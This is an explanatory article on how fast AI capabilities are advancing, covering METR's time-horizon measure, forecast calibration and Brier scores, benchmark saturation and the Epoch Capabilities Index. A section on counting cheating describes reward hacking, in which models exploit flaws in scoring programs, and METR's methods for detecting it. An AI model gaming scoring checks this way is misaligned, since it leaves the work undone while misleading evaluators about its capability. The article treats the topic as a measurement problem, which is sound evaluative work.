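# How fast AI capabilities are advancing, and why expectations about them are hard to calibrate

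## What would a well-calibrated view of AI progress be?

A view of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is well calibrated when people's confidence in it matches how often judgements of that kind turn out to be right. Progress here means growth in what AI systems can do, from writing software to solving problems in mathematics. Companies, research institutes and governments try to measure how fast AI is advancing and forecast where it will lead, because plans for investment, regulation and safety depend on the answers. People who follow the field closely disagree widely. Many past forecasts expected too little progress, and others expected too much.

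In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra revised a forecast she had published only seven weeks earlier. The forecast was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, the nonprofit testing organisation where she now works. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes half the time. In mid-January the best model on this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought the trend might have steepened, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of around 12 hours. By 5 March she was calling her software forecasts "much too conservative"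 and guessing that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

That verdict is her own, and she gave it ten months before the forecast came due. The evidence was also noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. She seems to have been influenced by a simpler count. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Her median of 24 hours was therefore higher than the test could reliably measure. The forecast was probably too low, but nobody could say by how much.

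*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss. The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could manage without writing out their reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Their median forecast was that this time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028. In 2026, they roughly estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, though here too the model was near the limit of what the test could measure.

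### Four questions about pace

People who argue about whether AI is moving fast may be arguing about how capable systems are now, how fast they are improving, whether that rate is rising, or how fast the world is changing as a result. The kind and strength of evidence differ for each question.

Capability means what a system can do when tested under stated conditions. Tests usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and focus on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Frontier models can include unreleased ones that companies run internally.

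Improvement is easiest to describe by its doubling time. If the doubling time *d* is constant, growth is exponential, and a quantity multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*) over a period *t*. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two. Both doubling times have been reported for METR's time horizon. Seven months was METR's older estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and four months is the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

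However, the same proportional increase in task length can bring different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

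We can know how fast AI capabilities are advancing more precisely than how advanced they are now. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains unresolved.

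Exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8 gains more hours at each step, but its growth rate is constant. Growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter, and evidence of such a change is hard to check. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several readings. Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models one counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,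 AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors), says that the public models alone fit a pattern of one jump and an otherwise steady rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when one adds the unreleased models.

AI's effects on the world depend on diffusion, the spread of the technology into use, which may lag behind capability. METR itself warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human completion times come from people with little knowledge of the project. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

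A person can be right about one of these matters and wrong about another. Mira and all the numbers in the table below are invented.

| Question | Mira's belief | The facts | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable are systems now? | They complete 2-hour tasks | They complete 4-hour tasks | Too low |
| How fast do they improve? | Task length doubles every 6 months | Task length doubles every 6 months | None |
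| Is the rate rising? | Yes, doubling took 12 months a year ago | No, doubling took 6 months a year ago | Too high |
| How fast does the world change? | The share of firms using AI went from 10% to 40% in a year | It went from 10% to 15% | Too high |

Mira both overrates and underrates AI, so neither label describes her view. Her errors also differ in how much they distort her forecasts. Suppose she extends the six-month doubling unchanged, but starts from half the correct present level of 4 hours. She will expect 16-hour tasks in 18 months, and they will arrive in 12. Her forecasts will be off by one doubling time, however far ahead she looks. An error about the rate compounds. If she had started from the correct 4 hours but assumed that doubling takes 12 months, she would expect 32-hour tasks after three years, when the true figure would be 256 hours. By the same arithmetic, the 2.3-fold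 uncertainty about METR's horizons amounts to about five months if they double every four months, which is a problem for a one-year plan but minor for a ten-year plan.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities they give. The January forecasts that included the 24-hour horizon also listed five tasks that AI systems probably could not yet do but would manage by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecaster gave each a probability of about 80%, and so expected to be right on four of the five.

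The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

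Squaring the gap gives people a reason to state what they believe. Suppose an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which is due to chance, and the other term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 90%, a forecast of 90% scores 0.09 on average, while 100% scores 0.10 and a cautious 50% scores 0.25.

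A forecaster needs knowledge of the subject as well as calibration to get a low score. If half the events on a long list happen, someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Someone who knows the subject might give half the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If nine in ten of the first group happen and one in ten of the second, that person is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09.

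One forecast cannot show that someone is well calibrated, because calibration is about how often forecasts come true across many events. A 90% forecast that fails may be the one in ten that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to fail. A success is hardly more informative, because it was also likely for an overconfident forecaster whose "90%" events happen only 70% of the time. Even over ten such forecasts, the overconfident forecaster has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more right and so looking calibrated.

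The same caution applies to Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. A horizon above 40 hours at the end of 2026 would fall in a range she gave a 20% chance, and a calibrated forecaster's outcomes fall in such a range one time in five. Her quick revision was still reasonable, because new data can justify changing a forecast without being a fair test of the forecaster. The five tasks she put at 80% would not settle how well calibrated she is either. Even if each 80% were exactly right and the tasks were independent, three or fewer would come true about 26% of the time. In practice the tasks are correlated. A year of unexpectedly fast progress tends to make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, so twenty forecasts about one year may amount to only a few independent tests.

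### Alarmism and complacency

Alarmism is judging AI's capability, pace or consequences to be greater, or more certain, than the evidence supports, and complacency is judging them to be smaller, slower or safer to ignore than it supports. Both terms depend on the evidence available when someone made the judgement, so the outcome alone does not decide whether either applies. A person who gave a disaster a 99% chance on weak evidence was alarmist even if the disaster happened. Preparing for a disaster one gives a 5% chance is not alarmist if 5% is a fair reading of the evidence.

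People on any side of the debate can overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Two commentaries from November 2026 made opposite criticisms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that benchmarks and influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real research work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that people who made large revisions to their expectations after METR's finding at Anthropic had been underestimating the pace of progress. Much of both criticisms could be true, since the first is mainly about real work and the second is about how fast models improve. One forecaster can also make both errors at once. The forecaster behind the 24-hour prediction had made predictions for 2025 that were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

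### Judging an emerging technology

AI is harder to judge than an established technology because it is still emerging. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compared the definitions in 12 core studies and identified five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Under the paper's definition, an emerging technology's most prominent impact is still to come. Forecasters have to work from a short record, with measures that are still changing and without knowing what people will use the technology for.

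METR's record is short, since it introduced the time horizon only in March 2025 and the models on its chart go back only to 2019. The measure has also changed. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. Estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The results were becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices as the test approached saturation, where the best systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended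 tasks, according to Newsroom America. These should help with saturation, but they also change the measure again.

Calibration is even harder when people don't yet know how a technology will be used. Rotolo and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, where people can name the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ambiguity, where they cannot yet name all the outcomes. A Brier score can only grade forecasts on questions that somebody thought to ask. One example they take from earlier work is wireless communication, which began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was later used to communicate with lighthouses and other places beyond the telegraph wires, then to carry voices and broadcasts, and much later to carry data over Wi-Fi. A forecaster in that first laboratory could have been perfectly calibrated on questions about measuring waves without thinking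 to ask about broadcasting.

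## What do measurements of task length show?

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is advancing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that after METR's November 2026 update, the best public models had a horizon of about one human working week, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Producing such figures takes several steps beyond watching a model attempt a task.

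### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others come from a collection called HCAST and take people between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A program scores every attempt, and where it gives partial marks, METR sets the score that counts as success.

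METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow times less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

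METR then has each model try the same tasks, six times each in its current procedure. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. How long the model takes doesn't affect the calculation. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for five hours. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could easily share them out.

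Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by *β*. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* / 2^(ln 4 / *β*). This is shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap is wider when the curve is shallower.

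Finally, METR plots the horizons of frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, but an exponential trend fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than either. It has not used a trend that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off.

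### What a horizon of 289 minutes means

On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between them is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success differ by ln 4, or 1.386, between 80% and 50%, so the steepness *β* is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

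The same slope gives an estimate of the 95% horizon. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50% success and ln 19, or 2.94, at 95%. Each halving of task length raises it by 0.41, so the difference amounts to 7.3 halvings. Halving the 50% horizon of 289 minutes that many times gives a 95% horizon of just under 2 minutes. METR did not measure this figure, which is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

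The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, again measured in human time. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length. For a task of length *t*, it would be *p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would always be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that is 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR's curve gives.

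| Chance of success | Task length on the logistic curve | Task length at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |

The logistic curve implies that Opus 4.5 would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks, while the constant-failure-rate model implies 87%.

In Ord's model, longer tasks are harder because they contain more opportunities to fail. The model implies that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly 5 across the AI models in their 2025 paper. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about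 a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six attempts at only about one task in 64.

A 50% horizon therefore describes a mixture of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and we can't tell which are which from how long they take a person. This variation also flattens the curve, because a model will fail some short tasks however often it tries and will succeed on some very long ones.

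The unusually shallow slope for Opus 4.5 may be partly noise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Its 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, or 4 times as long. That ratio is much closer to Ord's 3.1, although 16 hours is at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

### The series from 2019 to November 2026

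When METR introduced the time horizon, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks. The table below shows the best estimates for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

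| Model | Release | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

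The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses, but it depends even more on the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the more recent doubling times by about a fifth. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time roughly in half with either set of tasks. The agreement in the first row is only weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused its old estimates for them.

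The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was in its regularisation, a part of the curve fit that limits extreme values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The January estimate was 5.3 hours, a difference far smaller than the width of the interval. Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours after the correction, and in May METR added Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours.

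Kinniment and colleagues updated the series on 20 November with longer tasks and results from public models. According to Faisal, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks of about a working week, although models did worse than people on METR's new tasks that require judgement. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of the range Cotra forecast in January and far below the 100 hours she guessed in March.

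A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the January update, had also described growth since 2024 as tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before that. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November update shows no slowdown so far.

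A comparison of two 21-month periods suggests that progress has accelerated, in the sense that the doubling time has fallen. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That is a tenfold increase, or one doubling every 6.3 months. Over the next 21 months, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 40 hours, which is a 60-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

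This comparison uses only three models, and the last figure comes from a different set of tasks. But even if the true horizon for GPT-6 Astra were only 20 hours, the doubling time over the second period would be 4.3 months. Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones strengthens the case for acceleration, because most of the growth in the first period was across that easy range and was still slower than in the second.

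There is much less evidence that the doubling time has continued to fall. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 2.9 months (89 days), and the November figure is 3.6 months. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown either. The simplest reading is that growth sped up around 2024 and has been roughly steady since.

### Too few long tasks

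To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. If a model solves nearly everything, METR can't tell where its success rate would fall to 50%. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, which is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR attributed that upper limit of more than 20 hours to noise. The January update raised the number of long tasks to 31, which reduced the upper end to 2.3 times the estimate.

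By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The interval for the task length it can handle runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. Lee reports that David Rein, who works at METR, publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was. METR accepted this objection. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives the short length of the original tasks as the reason to build much longer ones, and the November update followed.

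METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of similar tasks, the tasks within those groups and the attempts at each task. The intervals therefore mainly show how much an estimate might change if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. An easier selection would raise the horizons of all the models together. For this reason, the intervals are not a good way to judge whether one model is better than another. This is also one reason why the growth rate is more certain than the level of the horizons.

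The choice of scaffold, the software through which a model works on a task, also affects the measured horizon. When METR ran the same models on the same original tasks with a different scaffold, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o had success rates that differed between the two scaffolds by more than chance would explain.

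### Whose time sets the length?

METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and used estimates for the other 26. The original set had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the number of long tasks more than doubled while the number with measured times fell. As models improve, their measured horizons depend increasingly on these long tasks.

METR's measured times are averages of only the successful attempts. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded on 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so almost half were left out. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another fails after six, the failed attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than two hours, but the average ignores it. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons went up by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals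 14% wider.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and has been less open about this than about the artificiality of its tasks. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR describes its testers as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are therefore an unusual group, but we can't tell from this whether they are faster or slower than the people whose work AI might do.

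If METR's testers take twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon will be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time will be the same. The doubling time changes only if that factor differs between short and long tasks. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not check. A tenfold difference between METR's recorded times might then be a twelvefold difference for people of equal skill, and the true doubling time would be 3.3 months rather than 3.6. If METR instead overestimated the length of its longest tasks, the true doubling time would be longer than 3.6 months. Witkin's objection therefore applies much more strongly to the level of the horizon than to its growth.

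The choice of people matters most when some of them already know the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own coding jobs and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor 320 minutes would take a maintainer between 18 and 64 minutes. METR says, for this reason, its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

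METR largely agrees with Witkin's other main criticism, that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner ones. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

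### How should METR count cheating?

A model can get a good score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR removed or changed some tasks in January because they made reward hacking too easy. It also uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review these attempts and decide whether to change the score.

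The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's does, leaving the attempts out would make the horizon 2.4 times as long as counting them as failures, and counting them as successes would make it 4.3 times as long.

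Each of the three choices affects the result. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its capability, even though the attempt left the work undone. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice will also affect the estimated doubling time.

### Is 50% success a useful standard?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, has objected to the 50% standard. Few people would rely on a tool that fails half the time, and headlines about tasks that AI "can do" usually leave out the failure rate. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones that are hard to design and to time people doing. A few broken tasks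 could also distort the result.

The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 shows how large that distortion could be. An error of one percentage point in the success rate changes the estimated horizon by about 7% near 50%, but mistaking 99% for 98% changes it more than threefold. If design faults made even 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach a 99% success rate at any task length.

The 50% standard is therefore sensible for tracking a trend, but it can mislead about a single model. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, so anyone who needed reliable results on half-hour tasks would have seen little progress.

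The required success rate also affects how soon a capability seems to arrive. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the 2025 paper, it is 2.3 doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reached 50%. With the wider gap measured for Opus 4.5, the delay would be about a year.

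## What do benchmark scores and combined indices show?

METR's time horizon is measured mostly on software tasks. Benchmarks cover many more subjects and are simpler to score, since the result is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. But these scores often stop being informative well before they reach 100%.

MMLU, once the most cited test of language models, is a typical example. It asks four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, so guessing gives 25%. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately reach is roughly 93%. GPT-4 was within seven points of that limit, so anyone who followed only MMLU would have seen progress almost stop after 2023. AI companies have since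 stopped reporting MMLU scores.

### Three hard benchmarks

Researchers responded with much harder tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules, all of which people can solve. Humanity's Last Exam, co-written by MMLU's lead author, has expert questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

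| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (o3-mini, early 2025) | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1, April 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, and the Humanity's Last Exam scores come from Lee.

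These scores rose very fast, but comparing their speeds is of little use for judging which skill improved fastest. If all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, the same improvement will raise scores more slowly.

### What can change the meaning of a score?

The two FrontierMath scores in the table come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43. Faulty problems can't explain much of the low starting score. If Tier 4 had the same error rate and every error made a problem impossible, about 29 sound problems would have remained. A model that scored 5% would have solved two or three of those, or about 7%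 to 10%.

Scores are harder to interpret when a benchmark has both faulty problems and leaked answers. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, asks models to fix real software bugs and tests their fixes. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The audited problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems are faulty. A model that wrote its own correct fixes could lose up to 16 points that a model would keep if it remembered the published fixes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. Epoch rated the benchmark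 "Flawed" in September 2026, and the weekly AI newsletter thezvi reported in November that Epoch's reviews had found severe issues in several common benchmarks.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter even more. On 3 September 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same support, while the Provider Adapter harness let GPT-6 Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text a model has in front of it as it works. In a long game, past moves fill up the context, so the system has to select what to keep.

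Changing the software added 37 points to Astra's score, whereas moving from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra had added only about 33. Both of Astra's scores are valid, but the 62.7% is the one to compare with other models, as the foundation does. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a customer could get from the model with good supporting software. It isn't comparable to another model's standard score, because that model might also do much better with software made for it. The increase from 62.7% to 99.9% also doesn't measure progress over time.

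### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Since each benchmark is informative for only a few years, Epoch AI combines dozens of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with difficulty in place of the logarithm of task length. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score.

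Take two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2. The easy one has a difficulty of 145 and the hard one 160.

| Model's ability | Expected score, easy test | Expected score, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 155 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |

Epoch does the reverse and estimates abilities from scores. Suppose one model takes only the easy test and scores 88%. The natural logarithm of its odds of success is 2. Dividing that by the slope gives 10, so the model's ability is 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 155. Another model takes only the hard test and scores 27%. Its log-odds are −1, so its ability is 5 points below that test's difficulty of 160, which is also 155. The index rates the two models as equal even though they have no test in common.

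Epoch doesn't know the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so it estimates them together with the abilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This works only if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

The example also shows why a saturated test adds little to the index. On the easy test, going from 95% to 97% takes 2.7 points of ability, while going from 50% to 52% takes only 0.4. Faulty questions therefore distort ability estimates most near the top of a test, as they do METR's horizons at high success rates.

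Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page on GPT-6 Astra give these values for leading models:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch finds a break in the trend around April 2024. With data up to December 2025, the best score had grown about 90% faster after the break than before it, at about 15 points a year. An update in September 2026 gave 14 points a year since September 2024. On the public index, then, progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since. (Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.)

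The ECI and METR's time horizon both sped up, but by different amounts. The ECI rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by 24.7 in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, which is 50% faster. Over the same two periods, the time horizon's doubling time fell from 6.3 months to 3.6, which means it grew 75% faster.

### Do the scales have equal steps?

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that there may be no fact about which of these figures is right. Measuring how much faster progress has become requires a scale on which every step is the same size. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But a pupil who goes from 40% to 60% on a maths test may not have improved by the same amount as one who goes from 60% to 80%. Lewis thinks every measure of AI capability has this problem.

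The invented series below shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the scale. One company releases a model every six months, and each model takes the same test.

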